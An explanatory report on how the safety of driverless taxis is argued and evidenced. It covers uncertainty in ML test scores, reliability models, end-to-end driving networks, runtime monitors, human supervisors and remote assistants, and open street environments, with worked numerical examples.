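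One suggestion for pedestrian detection is to simplify the requirement and detect all obstacles, human or not. The taxi then doesn't need to recognize that someone in a dinosaur costume is a person. But it may brake for drifting plastic bags, and it can't distinguish a child, who may run, from a bollard, which won't. The simpler requirement is enough to support a claim that the taxi doesn't drive into things in front of it, but it offers little support for a claim that the taxi anticipates what people are about to do.

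### How doubt about the data weakens a test score

Suppose the taxi company requires its pedestrian detector to be right at least 98% of the time, and the detector passes 39,800 of 40,000 tests, or 99.5%. With so many tests, chance has little effect on the measured rate, and the 95% interval for the true rate is about 99.4% to 99.6%.

That interval assumes that the test labels are correct and that the selected tests represent what the detector will meet in use, but either assumption may be wrong. Burton, Herd and Zacchi (2024) offer a way to combine an opinion about a learned function with opinions about the evidence for it in *Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation of Quantitative ML Safety Requirements*.

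Their method uses subjective logic, a form of probability calculus that keeps ignorance about a claim separate from evidence against it. An opinion about a claim consists of belief *b*, disbelief *d* and uncertainty *u*, which sum to one. Herd, Zacchi and Burton (2024), in *A Deductive Approach to Safety Assurance*, give the formulas for *r* passes and *s* failures:

*b* = *r*/(*r* + *s* + 2), *d* = *s*/(*r* + *s* + 2), *u* = 2/(*r* + *s* + 2).

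Before any tests, *u* is 1. After 39,800 passes and 200 failures, *b* is about 0.995, *d* is 0.005 and *u* is 0.00005. If there is no prior reason to expect one result more than the other, the analyst adds half of *u* to *b* to get a single estimate.

In a simplified version of such a calculation, suppose reviewers are 98.5% confident that the labels and the selection are sound, and treat the results as worthless if they aren't. Belief falls to 0.985 × 0.995, or about 0.980. Disbelief stays near 0.005, and the remaining 0.015 is uncertainty. The estimate is then 0.980 plus half of 0.015, or about 98.76%, which is still above the 98% target. But an uncertainty of 0.015 is what 131 fully trustworthy tests would leave, so the 95% interval widens to between roughly 96% and 99.9%. Because its lower end is below the target, the same 40,000 results no longer show that the detector meets its requirement.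 Another 40,000 tests from the same source would make almost no difference.

A test set with a few wrong labels is still useful. If at most 1% of the labels are wrong, correcting them can lower a score of 99.5% to 98.5% at worst, which still meets the target. A second team can also resolve this doubt, perhaps within a week, by checking a sample to estimate the share of wrong labels. Doubt about how the pictures were selected has no such limit, because the component may fail any number of times in situations they leave out.

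Fraunhofer's *Machine learning metrics as indicator for AI safety* gives a smaller example of the same effect. A network's measured recall, the share of the objects present that it finds, is 98%. The cautious estimate from that measurement is 96%, and it falls to about 95% when the analysts also consider calibration, or how well the network's stated confidence matches how often it is right. The article draws on *Can you trust your ML metrics?* (Herd and Burton, 2024), which argues more generally that single scores such as accuracy and recall are only partial and indirect evidence of the safety risk.

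### From missed frames to collisions

Even a trusted score on single pictures doesn't establish a collision rate, because it doesn't show whether a detector will miss the same person repeatedly. Two detectors could each miss 1% of the pedestrians in a set of single pictures, then be used in cars whose cameras take 20 pictures a second. The first misses at random, so if it misses a pedestrian in one picture, it almost certainly detects her in the next. The second can't detect people in grey coats against grey walls, who make up 1% of the set. It misses such a person in every picture until the car reaches him, so only the second detector is likely to kill someone.

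Misses do come in runs. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote safety-case templates for the British defence laboratory Dstl, cite a tracker, surely worse than today's, that lost 19% of pedestrians over 20 consecutive frames. A detector that missed at random, even half the time, would overlook someone for 20 frames in a row only about once in a million. Independence matters just as much between sensors. If two cameras each miss 15% of vehicles and their failures are independent, both miss the same vehicle about 2% of the time. If the same glare blinds both, the figure could be as high as 15%.

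An average can also hide poor performance on a particular group. The certification company UL points out that a model with 95% overall accuracy may detect some kinds of pedestrian much less often. Suppose a detector fails on 200 of 40,000 pictures, and all 200 failures are among the 800 pictures that show wheelchair users. Its overall score is 99.5%, but it misses one wheelchair user in four.

The consequences of a missed detection also depend on when it happens. Overlooking someone on the far pavement usually does no harm, but overlooking the same person in front of a car travelling at 40 miles an hour may be fatal. To estimate system risk from component errors, the analyst therefore needs a model of how errors, motion and surroundings interact over time.

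In *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020) built a probabilistic model of an unmanned aircraft taxiing along a runway in a flight simulator. A neural network uses images from a wing camera to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline, and a conventional controller steers accordingly. The system-level claim is that the aircraft stays within two metres of the line. The model tracks the aircraft's position over time, since each estimate affects the steering and so the aircraft's later position. They also added a detector for unusual images, because their earlier work had found that such images could mislead the network. When the inputs look unlike the data used to build the model, the model assigns equal probability to every position to represent ignorance of where the aircraft is.

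Unlike a recall score, the method gives a probability for something that matters to safety. It is much easier to apply here because the claim is about one distance in metres and the aircraft taxis at constant speed. A city street with pedestrians has no comparable single quantity.

### Weighting errors by how often they occur

In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues find three faults in ordinary accuracy tests. The test set rarely matches what the system will meet in use, it covers a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, and the tests don't measure how easily a small change to an input can change the answer. Their reliability model addresses these faults with two kinds of evidence: the probability of each input in service (the operational profile) and how often the classifier stays correct when an input varies slightly (robustness).

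The model estimates λ, the probability that the classifier gets the next random input wrong. In simplified form, the analyst divides the possible inputs into small regions. If region *i* comes up with probability *p*ᵢ and the classifier is wrong on a share *m*ᵢ of the inputs in it, then

λ = *p*₁*m*₁ + *p*₂*m*₂ + *p*₃*m*₃ + …

Suppose the pedestrian detector's operating conditions are divided into three coarse regions. In daylight, where 90% of pedestrians appear, it misses 1 in 10,000. Another 9.9% appear on dry nights, where it misses 1 in 1,000, and 0.1% on nights of heavy rain, where it misses 1 in 20. Then λ is about 0.00024, or one miss in 4,200 pedestrians. If the company doubles the share of its trips made on dry nights, λ rises by more than a third, even though the software is unchanged.

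In the real model, the regions are tiny neighbourhoods of similar images, which requires some strong assumptions. First, every image in a neighbourhood must have the same correct answer. This is plausible because, in the image collections examined in earlier studies, images of different things were usually separated by at least three to seven times the neighbourhood's radius. Second, the analyst must estimate the operational profile from data collected in service, even though each image consists of thousands or millions of pixel values. Finally, successive inputs must be independent, but frames from the same video are not.

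Zhao and colleagues have demonstrated how the model can calculate an expected value for λ, or a bound on it at a chosen confidence. They applied it to synthetic data, benchmark images and a simulated autonomous underwater vehicle. For the taxi company, the model is perhaps most useful for showing which numbers are missing. The company can measure *m*ᵢ for rainy nights by staging tests, but *p*ᵢ depends on where and when its customers travel, and on the weather.

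### Driving with a single network

The pedestrian detector discussed so far is a separate part whose output somebody can check. In end-to-end driving, one network turns camera images into steering and braking commands, and nothing inside it has to correspond to a pedestrian, so a requirement to find 98% of pedestrians has no component to apply to. The company loses both the specification and the ability to assess the system part by part, and has to judge the driving as a whole.

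This approach has reached paying passengers. The British company Wayve (2026), which describes its technology as end-to-end AI, began supervised rides with Uber in London in September. The cars still have human drivers ready to take over, according to CBS News' *Uber robotaxis hit London's streets, but with humans still behind the wheel* (2026). In the same week, Tesla put a few driverless Cybercabs on the road for paying customers in Austin, Texas, according to The Information's *In London, Wayve Launched Its Own Robotaxi*.

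Waymo doubts that a single network is enough. Its head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, says in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that even the best AI models "still hallucinate". Waymo has a commercial interest in this view, since its rivals hope to catch up with simpler systems. But there is little independent evidence that those systems are safe. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a review of the field, finds that the public evidence is still mostly benchmark scores and that formal verification is much less developed.

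Waymo compromises by training its model end to end but also having it output objects and road elements in a form that other software can check during the drive (*Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving*, 2025). Engineers can therefore still apply a requirement about pedestrians to those outputs. However, the test evidence increasingly depends on machine learning too. In February, Waymo (2026) introduced a generative model that produces camera and laser images for simulated drives. If that model depicts wheelchair users inaccurately, good simulated results are weak evidence of how the car will behave around real ones.

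Formal verification is of some use for end-to-end networks, at least small ones. In *Testing Between the Test Cases*, Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) trained four networks to steer a simulated car on two roads and asked whether fog, night or low sun could make it leave its lane. The car has 67 centimetres to spare on each side. By their formula, a steady steering error of less than one degree at 20 miles an hour would use up that margin in about two seconds.

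For each spot on the road, researchers took one picture in clear conditions and one in a condition such as fog. They then passed every possible blend of the two through the network, layer by layer, to calculate limits that the steering command can't exceed. On one road they did this for 133 spots. Testing every combination of ten fog strengths at each spot would take 10^133 runs, while the calculation took minutes. It identified conditions in which the networks trained only on clear pictures failed, without anyone driving the car in those conditions. It also gave preliminary evidence that a network can pass at both ends of the range and fail somewhere in between.

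Even the largest of these networks, with about 100,000 neurons, only steers at a constant speed, and the measurements exclude intersections. Ghalan and colleagues could not cover rain because the simulator generates it partly at random, and blending a clear picture with a foggy one only approximates light fog. The method also needs a limit to check against. Lane keeping has a limit in centimetres, but there is no such limit for the proper response to a pedestrian who hesitates at the kerb.

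Vision-language-action models make the specification even harder to write. They developed from general-purpose language models and turn camera images and instructions in ordinary language into movements of a car or a robot. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) notes that a passenger could tell the car to reverse while somebody is standing behind it. Designers therefore have to anticipate what passengers may say as well as what may happen on the road.

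Yu and colleagues wrote a safety case for one such system, SimLingo, which drives in a simulator. They divide the argument by situation, such as overtaking, reversing or being at an intersection, with branches for rejecting dangerous instructions and accepting safe ones. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) instead divides the argument for an end-to-end system using a checklist adapted from factory quality control. Engineers can therefore divide the argument even when the system has no separate components. But the evidence for every branch comes from tests of the same network, and retraining it to fix a problem in one branch may create problems in another.

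General-purpose models may narrow the semantic gap in one respect. A model that has learned from much of the internet is more likely to recognise the child in the dinosaur costume than one that has seen only street scenes, which would make the taxi safer. But the assessor still has to decide what counts as a correct response in situations nobody has listed.

### Bounding the component with monitors

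The company may not need to explain the network if it places a simpler monitor between the network and the wheels. The monitor would slow or stop the car whenever the network's output was dangerous, so the safety case would depend mainly on the monitor and the fallback.

For some claims, this works well. Rueß and Burton describe emergency braking in terms of a set of safe situations, and engineers must prove that braking from any situation in the set leads to another in the set. If the monitor always takes over before the car leaves the set, it doesn't matter how the network reached its decision. Restricting the task makes this easier. A shuttle that drives at 10 miles an hour on a fenced campus can stop within about three metres, so the monitor only has to detect something solid ahead. Burton and Herd likewise cite earlier work that made a convincing case for a simple learned function because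 the developers knew the relevant properties of its environment with high certainty.

Bloomfield and colleagues combine three kinds of monitor, which they call guards. An environment guard checks for conditions unlike those in the training data. A health guard makes small changes to the input and checks whether the network's output stays the same. A behaviour guard enforces limits, such as a maximum speed in bad weather. Conventional software then carries out the recovery action, so traditional evidence is enough for that part.

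The environment guard is the hardest to get right. Burton and Herd explain that engineers can't properly validate a detector of unfamiliar inputs without a precise definition of familiar ones, and the semantic gap again makes that definition difficult. Truly unfamiliar inputs are also rare, so there are few real examples to test with. Health guards have a different weakness. If a network is consistently wrong, small changes to the picture won't expose the mistake.

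Herd and colleagues offer a way to calculate what a guard contributes. The probability that the system meets its guarantee is the probability that its assumptions hold times its success rate when they do, plus the probability that they fail times its success rate when they fail. Suppose the assumptions hold 99% of the time, and the system then succeeds 99.9% of the time. If the guards prevent failure in half of the cases where the assumptions don't hold, the overall failure rate is 0.6%. If they prevent it in 90% of those cases, the rate is 0.2%. Better guards can remove most of the risk in this example, but the company would have to know how often its assumptions fail and how often the guards work when they do, and it has the least evidence for these two numbers.

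False alarms limit how cautious a guard can be. Suppose a guard checks the road ten times a second and stops the car wrongly once in a million checks. If 200 taxis each drive 12 hours a day, the fleet makes about 86 unnecessary emergency stops daily, some in front of other traffic. Bloomfield and colleagues list overzealous guards among the defeaters of this architecture, along with guards that have difficulty in the same situations as the component they check.

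Shared difficulties are a particular concern when the guard also uses machine learning. Waymo (2026) described an independent, AI-based layer that checks every path its driving software proposes. Such a layer can still add a lot of safety if it makes different mistakes from the software it checks, but showing this requires evidence about the two together.

A monitor can react only to what it can already detect. A taxi with good brakes travelling at 45 miles an hour on a dry road needs about 35 metres to stop, even if the monitor reacts within a third of a second. If someone steps out from behind a van 8 metres ahead, the monitor can prevent the collision only if the taxi was already driving below about 20 miles an hour. The company can impose that limit on streets lined with parked cars. Where the taxis drive faster, the pedestrian's safety depends on the network slowing the taxi before anyone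 steps out.

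## What remains uncertain about the people

The taxi company can freeze its driving software and put the same version through the same million tests twice. It can't do this with remote assistants, because they get tired, learn from the first test and change jobs. Police and insurers have recorded human drivers' crashes for decades, so a collision rate for ordinary driving is easier to find for people than for networks. But hardly any such record exists for the jobs that automation creates, such as advising a fleet of cars from an office.

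### Five roles

People appear in the safety case in five roles. For each, the company has to assume something about how they behave.

| Role | In the taxi service | What the safety case assumes | Evidence that could support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervising | Safety driver in a test car | Notices a rare failure after hours without one | Failures staged without warning on ordinary shifts |
| Taking over | The same driver, or a remote driver | Regains control in the time available, even if slow to react | The full spread of takeover times in real cars |
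| Answering questions from afar | Remote assistant | Answers in time, understands the scene and gives sound advice | Reviews of past calls, and drills in which many cars call at once |
| Being served | Passenger | Stays seated and keeps the doors shut while the car is moving | Trials with members of the public |
| Sharing the space | Pedestrians, cyclists, police officers | Behave around driverless cars much as they did during testing | Street observations, repeated as people get used to the cars |

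Supervision matters to a driverless taxi's safety case even though the taxi has no supervisor on board, because California requires test miles with a safety driver. Passengers and passers-by are especially hard to study in advance because the company neither hires nor trains them.

Developers seldom look at all these people together. In *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments*, Preston, Sujan and Habli (2025) reviewed 22 demonstration projects supported by a University of York programme. Only one used a method for mapping the whole work system of people, tasks, tools, organisation and surroundings. That project's researchers observed and interviewed people at the Welsh Ambulance Service before recommending how to use an AI tool there. A project on fruit-picking robots listed hazards and scored their severity, but Preston and colleagues could not tell whether it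 had considered the full system in which the robots and human pickers would work. They also warn that automation in intensive care could take nurses away from the bedside, which a test of the machine alone wouldn't reveal. They judged the projects with hindsight and did not show that the omissions caused any harm.

### Why there is no fixed error rate

A single error rate for the assistants, such as one piece of bad advice per 1,000 calls, could be right for a quiet Tuesday and wrong for a Saturday night. *Vigilance decrements in air traffic control as an aviation safety risk*, a review of research on controllers' lapses, lists fatigue, monotony, disrupted body clocks and high mental load as separate causes. Controllers become less alert when traffic is light and process information less well when it surges.

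Trust also affects performance. Drivers who get a very early request to take over may treat it as a false alarm and ignore it, according to *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026).

How well people notice hazards may also depend on the interface. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 18 people monitored a simulated self-driving car and a simulated drone while up to three other vehicles closed in. The participants had screens, a vest that vibrated to show where the hazards were, or both. They rated their awareness higher with the vest than with screens alone and reported no extra workload. But an earlier comparison linked such self-ratings more closely to confidence than to accurate knowledge, and the participants gave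 higher ratings even when they had only the vest. The ratings therefore don't establish that people with a vest would catch more hazards.

### The ironies of automation

How often the machine needs help also affects how well people give it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. Designers who think operators are unreliable automate everything they can and leave the operators the tasks they can't automate. The operators must also watch the machine and take over when it fails. But people lose skills they don't use, and a machine that rarely fails gives them little practice. When they have to step in, something unusual has probably gone wrong, so they need more skill than before. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training.

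Suppose the taxi company's assistants take 400 calls a day. Of these, 380 are easy, and the assistants get 1 in 1,000 of them wrong. The other 20 are hard, and the assistants get 1 in 20 wrong. That makes about 1.4 pieces of bad advice a day, or one per 290 calls. A software update then lets the taxis handle 19 out of every 20 easy cases by themselves. The assistants now take 39 calls a day and give bad advice about once a day, or once per 38 calls. They are no worse at the job, but about half of their calls are now hard, up from 1 in 20. If lack of practice then doubles their error rate on hard calls, they give bad advice about twice a day, which is more than before the update.

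The better software also makes the assistants harder to test. By the 3/*p* rule, showing that they give bad advice less than once in 1,000 calls takes about 3,000 calls without an error. The company would need eight days to collect these at the old call rate and 11 weeks at the new one, and it may well release another update before then. It can stage extra calls, as airlines send pilots back to the simulator, which would provide practice as well as evidence. But staged calls will contain only the difficulties that their inventor thought of.

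### Watching for rare failures

Bainbridge also relied on experiments about keeping watch. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, trace these back to studies Mackworth published starting in 1948, in which people detected fewer brief targets the longer they watched. Experience doesn't seem to prevent this. *The Sustained Attention Paradox* cites research in which trained lifeguards became significantly less vigilant within 10 minutes. Driverless cars carry a similar risk. In Tempe, Arizona, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018 while its safety driver was looking at a phone.

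In *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* (Ficarella, Maille and colleagues, 2026), 12 volunteers supervised a simplified autopilot for about 90 minutes. Whenever it made a significant change to the altitude, speed, heading or flaps, they had to judge whether the change followed a rule. The changes came 8 to 92 seconds apart. Volunteers reacted roughly a quarter of a second more slowly after the longest waits than after the shortest, but were no less accurate. They gave no answer in about 10% of trials, and about 90% of their answers were correct, so they judged only about four changes in five correctly.

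Unlike Mackworth's observers, these volunteers did not perform measurably worse over time, although they blinked more. A break halfway through may have helped. The task was deliberately difficult, so the four-in-five figure is weak evidence about real pilots. But someone who supervises a good automated system may wait weeks for a failure, and an experiment with waits of up to 92 seconds can't show what that does to attention. Eye-tracking cameras are one possible safeguard, but in this experiment eye movements correctly predicted whether the next response would be fast or slow at most 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

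Miss rates are also ambiguous, as *Beyond detection rate* warns. Suppose a supervisor raises the alarm in 90% of real failures and in 24% of harmless events that look similar. An hour later, she raises it in only 70% of failures and 7% of harmless events. According to the standard model of signal detection, she can still tell the two apart as well as before, but has become more reluctant to raise the alarm. A clearer display might help her little, while assuring her that nobody will blame her for false alarms might help a lot.

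The company could measure its safety drivers' miss rate by staging failures, but the staging interferes with what it wants to measure. To show a miss rate below 1 in 100, it needs about 300 staged failures with no misses. If each driver meets many of them, failures are no longer rare and the drivers will watch for them. If the company spreads them over hundreds of drivers, it gets an average that could hide a few very inattentive people.

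### Taking over from the machine

A driver who notices a failure still has to act. Liang and colleagues reviewed 100 articles on how drivers take back control when the car asks them to. One earlier analysis of 520 cases found that mean takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across studies, with an overall average of 2.72 seconds. The review lists 23 factors that affect the time, including age, traffic and what the driver was doing. Takeover time also depends on more than the driver, since drivers take longer when they know they have more time.

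Many experiments give drivers 7 seconds to take over. The average takeover time is 2.72 seconds, but the times are skewed, and some drivers need much longer. Suppose the times follow a log-normal distribution, a common model for skewed data, with a mean of 2.7 seconds. If the standard deviation is 1 second, about 1 driver in 440 needs more than 7 seconds. If it is 2 seconds, 1 in 26 does. A safety case that quotes only the average therefore doesn't show how many drivers need more time than they are given.

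Takeover time, as Liang and colleagues define it, ends when the driver first deliberately steers or brakes, with the hazard still ahead. The studies that recommended a total time allowed an average of 6 more seconds to deal with it. Some real cars give far less warning. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes tests in which two cars prompted the driver to take over only about half a second before they left the lane.

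Drivers may get no request to take over if the car doesn't recognise the danger. In *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) studied this situation with 48 drivers in a moving simulator at the University of Leeds. Each driver completed four drives of about nine minutes, by day and after dark, with and without automation that steered the car and held it at 30 miles an hour. The researchers told them that the automation could not react to hazards. In every drive, a pedestrian crossed from the left, another crossed from the right, and an oncoming car turned across the driver's path. Three similar events looked threatening but did not develop into hazards.

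Drivers looked at the real hazards about equally early with and without automation, but with automation they acted about 0.6 to 1 second later. For the pedestrian from the left, drivers in manual control acted on average 0.6 seconds before the hazard developed, and drivers with automation acted 0.4 seconds after. At 30 miles an hour, a car travels 13 metres in a second. Camera footage showing the safety driver looking at the road is therefore poor evidence that the driver will act in time.

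Simulators work well for this kind of comparison because every driver meets the same hazards and nobody gets hurt. They are much worse for estimating the actual failure rate that a safety case needs. Lee's participants met an event about once a minute, drove for minutes at a time and knew that a crash would do no harm. The researchers also excluded trials with no recorded reaction, so the averages describe only people who reacted. Liang and colleagues note that takeover times in real cars can differ substantially from those in simulators. A simulator study this short cannot show how often a safety driver misses a failure after dozens of uneventful shifts.

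### Advice from a distance

*Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (2026) distinguishes remote assistance from remote driving by who does what, regardless of the operator's equipment. A remote driver also has to monitor the road continuously. The difference matters because a delay in assisting a stopped taxi usually only holds up traffic, while a late steering command can cause a crash.

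Much of what is publicly known about the assistants comes from an inquiry by US Senator Edward Markey. He wrote to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox in February 2026, and his office published the findings in March in *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

All seven companies declined to disclose how often their vehicles get help. *Aurora’s Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) states that the frequency "varies". May Mobility replied that its figures change quickly and aren't comparable with other companies'. All seven also said that their software would disregard dangerous advice. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, requires a truck to stay safe even if nobody answers, for example by pulling off the freeway. Its assistants work 12-hour shifts. Tesla said that its assistants can also drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles an hour.

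Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 assistants are on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, which together drive over four million miles a week. Each assistant therefore covers about 340 miles of driving per hour. Cruise, a former competitor, confirmed that its cars needed help about every four to five miles, according to *Safety, Efficiency, and Mental Workload of Predictive Display in Simulated Teledriving*. If Waymo's cars needed help that often, each assistant would get a call roughly every 50 seconds. If they needed it once per 100 miles, the calls would be about 18 minutes apart. The main worry would be overload at the higher rate and boredom at the lower one, and outsiders can't tell which rate is closer to the truth.

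The companies gave more information about delays. May Mobility reported a typical one-way delay of 100 to 140 milliseconds and a worst case of 500. Nuro reported 200, and Zoox a worst case of 333. Waymo reported 150 for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. At Motional, information took 300 milliseconds from the car to the assistant and 80 in the other direction. Aurora and Tesla gave no figures.

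These are delays on the connection. The senator had also asked how long it takes a person to start dealing with a car's request, which matters more to a safety case. A taxi at 45 miles an hour travels 5 metres in 250 milliseconds and 200 metres during a ten-second wait for an assistant.

The senator's office judges that the differences in delay expose "serious risks" and that employing assistants overseas adds to them. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that about half of Waymo's assistants work in the Philippines. Waymo requires them to have a local driving licence, not an American one, which the office considers unsafe. Its concern is reasonable, but it does not compare how often overseas and domestic assistants make mistakes. It also acknowledges that no research has established what delay is dangerous for remote assistance.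 The 300 milliseconds it cites as dangerous applies to remote driving.

The office has better grounds for doubting that the cars reject dangerous advice, because a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after an assistant gave it wrong information. Companies could test this claim by sending bad advice to cars on a test track and counting how often the software follows it. Independent research is of limited help so far. *Revisiting Direct Control* (Kuczma and Nowicki, 2026) found few user studies of remotely operated vehicles that used real vehicles.

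### A failure analysis from air traffic control

Before the company can measure how its assistants and software fail together, it has to work out which failures to look for. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) describes a method that treats the person and the machine as two decision loops, in which each observes the situation, makes sense of it, decides and acts. The analyst draws both loops, marks every point where information passes between them, and asks what could go wrong there.

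In one invented example, an AI system at an airport recommends the order in which aircraft should land. The example is loosely based on an incident in December 2023, when an air traffic controller with a heavy workload missed a chance to give an earlier landing to an aircraft that had declared a fuel emergency. In the example, an aircraft asks to make an unplanned landing, and the controller and the AI both analyse the data to work out where to fit the aircraft in. The AI then displays its recommendation, which becomes part of what the controller has to observe.

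Larwood and colleagues consider several problems a controller may have with a recommended order. The order may keep changing, or the controller may not understand it or may take too long to do so. A controller who can't understand a recommendation must still choose between it and their own plan. After several such experiences, the controller may stop reading the recommendations, which the analysts call disuse. Another controller may follow them without understanding them, which the analysts call misuse.

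They also trace the failure back to possible causes, such as traffic at the edge of what the AI was designed for, or a tiny change in the data that reorders the whole sequence. Each cause needs a different remedy. The airport can define the system's operating limits with a safety margin and warn the controller when traffic approaches them. Designers can stop the order from switching back and forth by making the system keep its recommendation until the data change by more than a set amount. Training may help with misuse and disuse, and managers can look for controllers who accept or reject suspiciously many recommendations.

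A test of the AI's accuracy could miss all of this, because even the best landing order is useless if the controller needs a minute to understand it and has only 20 seconds. The method produces no probabilities, and in this example nobody has checked it against a real control tower. But it replaces the vague assumption that the controller will supervise the AI with questions an experiment can answer, such as how often controllers accept a deliberately bad recommendation. In the taxi service, the same analysis applies in the other direction when an assistant marks a road as clear and the software has to interpret the mark.

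### "Safe to operate" and "operate safely"

British defence organisations traditionally assure machines and people separately. Equipment authorities use a safety case to argue that a ship or weapon is "safe to operate". Training authorities and commanding officers make sure the crew "operate safely". Spayne, Lacey and colleagues, in *Autonomy is the answer, what was the question again?*, compare this with driving in Britain, where a car needs a roadworthiness certificate and its driver a licence.

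Autonomy blurs the division between training and equipment authorities because the equipment now makes decisions that a trained person used to make. Spayne and colleagues imagine a warship's AI system detecting a fire near a leaking fuel valve. The system seals the compartment and removes the oxygen, which saves the ship but kills the engineers inside. A human chief engineer might have done the same or decided differently. Training authorities know how to examine the chief engineer but not how to check the data that trained the AI. Equipment authorities can't assess the AI's judgment with the methods they use for conventional software.

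Spayne and colleagues therefore propose a third category, "safe to operate itself safely". A system would first get interim approval for a particular environment, then full approval after a long record of safe operation, and the authority could withdraw either. Part of the evidence would therefore come from a period when the system is already in use. The existing checks on hardware and crew would continue. The proposal is still hypothetical, and the researchers were testing it through interviews when they published it.

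The argument about the driving licences of Waymo's assistants has a similar source. A licence certifies that someone can drive, but the assistants don't drive, and a driving test doesn't check whether they can understand a junction through a car's cameras. An American licence is reasonable evidence that they know American traffic rules, but very little evidence that they can do the rest of the job.

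### People as a source of resilience

Removing people may add uncertainty to the safety case rather than simplify it, because people, though hard to predict, also deal with surprises that no designer foresaw. The pilot who overrode the faulty Boeing 777 had no procedure for a failed accelerometer coming back into use. *Ironies of Automation* also says that operators are there partly because designers can't think of everything.

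Some evidence supports this view. In the incidents examined in *When Stopping Fails* (2026), many malfunctioning driverless cars needed first responders to contact remote assistance or switch off the self-driving system by hand. Wang and colleagues cite search-and-rescue research in which human-robot teams outperformed fully autonomous systems. Spayne and colleagues interviewed developers of autonomous ships and cars who had left out manual controls because they expected never to need them. Some later had to add controls, and others abandoned their trials. The interviewees preferred autonomy that an operator can turn up or down as conditions change.

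This resilience is difficult to credit in a safety case. Investigators study accidents, but a successful rescue often leaves no report, so nobody knows how common rescues are relative to accidents. In the driverless-car incidents, people solved problems that the machine itself had caused. People can improvise only if they are present, understand what is happening and can intervene.

The company can still find out how much it already depends on improvisation by recording every occasion on which an assistant, a passenger or a passer-by solves a problem that no procedure covers. If the company records 30 a month, anyone who plans to do without those people has to explain what the taxis will do in 30 situations a month that nobody has listed.

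## What remains uncertain about the environment

An open environment is one whose relevant conditions nobody can list completely in advance. A street is an open environment, and many of the situations that no procedure covers begin there. A removal firm leaves a wardrobe in the bus lane, or a marching band comes round the corner. The taxi company can add both to its list, but the list will still be incomplete.

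Some environments are more open than others. In a factory cell, a robot arm works behind a fence, and a switch on the gate cuts its power when somebody comes in. Engineers can list nearly everything the arm will meet because they decide what goes into the cell. A railway line is more open, because trees fall on it and people trespass despite the fences. But because a train can't steer, most of these events raise the same question of whether the track ahead is clear.

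The sea bed is an open environment mainly because people know so little about it. A robotic submersible works in murky water with poor maps and may run into an abandoned fishing net. A survey before the dive could settle many of these doubts, but it would cost money. City streets are much better mapped, but the people on them keep producing new situations, so any survey soon becomes incomplete.

Ordinary conditions also combine in many ways. If an engineer describes a street by ten factors, such as light, rain and road surface, and each factor has five possible values, there are 5^10 combinations, or almost 9.8 million. In *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026) accept that an urban street has too many possible scenarios for anyone to specify exhaustively.

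### Three stages of uncertainty

Uncertainty about the environment affects the taxi's driving in three stages. The world varies, sensors observe it imperfectly, and the software acts on a model of what they observed. In *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems*, Hunter, McDermid and Burton (2024) trace this account to a 1995 taxonomy by B. E. Lovell.

Suppose a self-driving taxi approaches a side street on a wet evening. A cyclist comes out of the street on some evenings but not others. If she does, raindrops on the camera may blur her outline, and a radar pulse may bounce off her without returning to the sensor. The software uses these signals to build a model in which a cyclist is 20 metres ahead and riding straight on, but she may be about to turn.

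Each stage needs its own remedy. Another radar would help with the second stage, but it wouldn't reveal which way the cyclist means to go. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) describes a crash that happened at the third stage. A driverless taxi was following an articulated bus. The taxi's sensors detected both halves of the bus and would have done well in a sensor test, but its tracking software followed the front half and disregarded the back half, which the taxi then hit.

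### Triggering conditions and the long tail

Triggering conditions, such as low sun, expose hidden weaknesses in the system. *Safety of the Intended Functionality Concept Integration into a Validation Tool Suite* (2023) describes confirming a suspected condition by simulating the same scenario with and without it, comparing the results, and looking for the threshold at which the condition starts to affect them. If the taxi stops in time in clear air and in fog with 80 metres of visibility, but not in thicker fog, then fog that cuts visibility below 80 metres is a triggering condition. The method works only for conditions that somebody already suspects.

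Rare conditions are not always dangerous. A taxi that brakes for any large object, for example, will probably cope with a camel the first time it encounters one. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) points out that some rare cases are easy even if the developers never saw them, while mostly hidden pedestrians are hard to detect however often they appear.

Familiar things can also be dangerous in a new combination. Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* gives the example of a person, a pole and a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground and a pedestrian is resting a hand on it, a self-driving car should stop, let the pedestrian cross and drive on. If a road worker is holding the pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign round. The training data may contain thousands of people, poles and stop signs but no examples that distinguish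 these two cases.

Triggering conditions have a long tail when a few are common and many are rare. Suppose that 20 common conditions each occur once in 100,000 miles, that 1,000 rare ones each occur once in ten million miles, and that one encounter in 1,000 ends in a crash. Over ten million miles, the taxis would have 2,000 encounters with common conditions, leading to two crashes, and 1,000 encounters with rare ones, leading to one crash.

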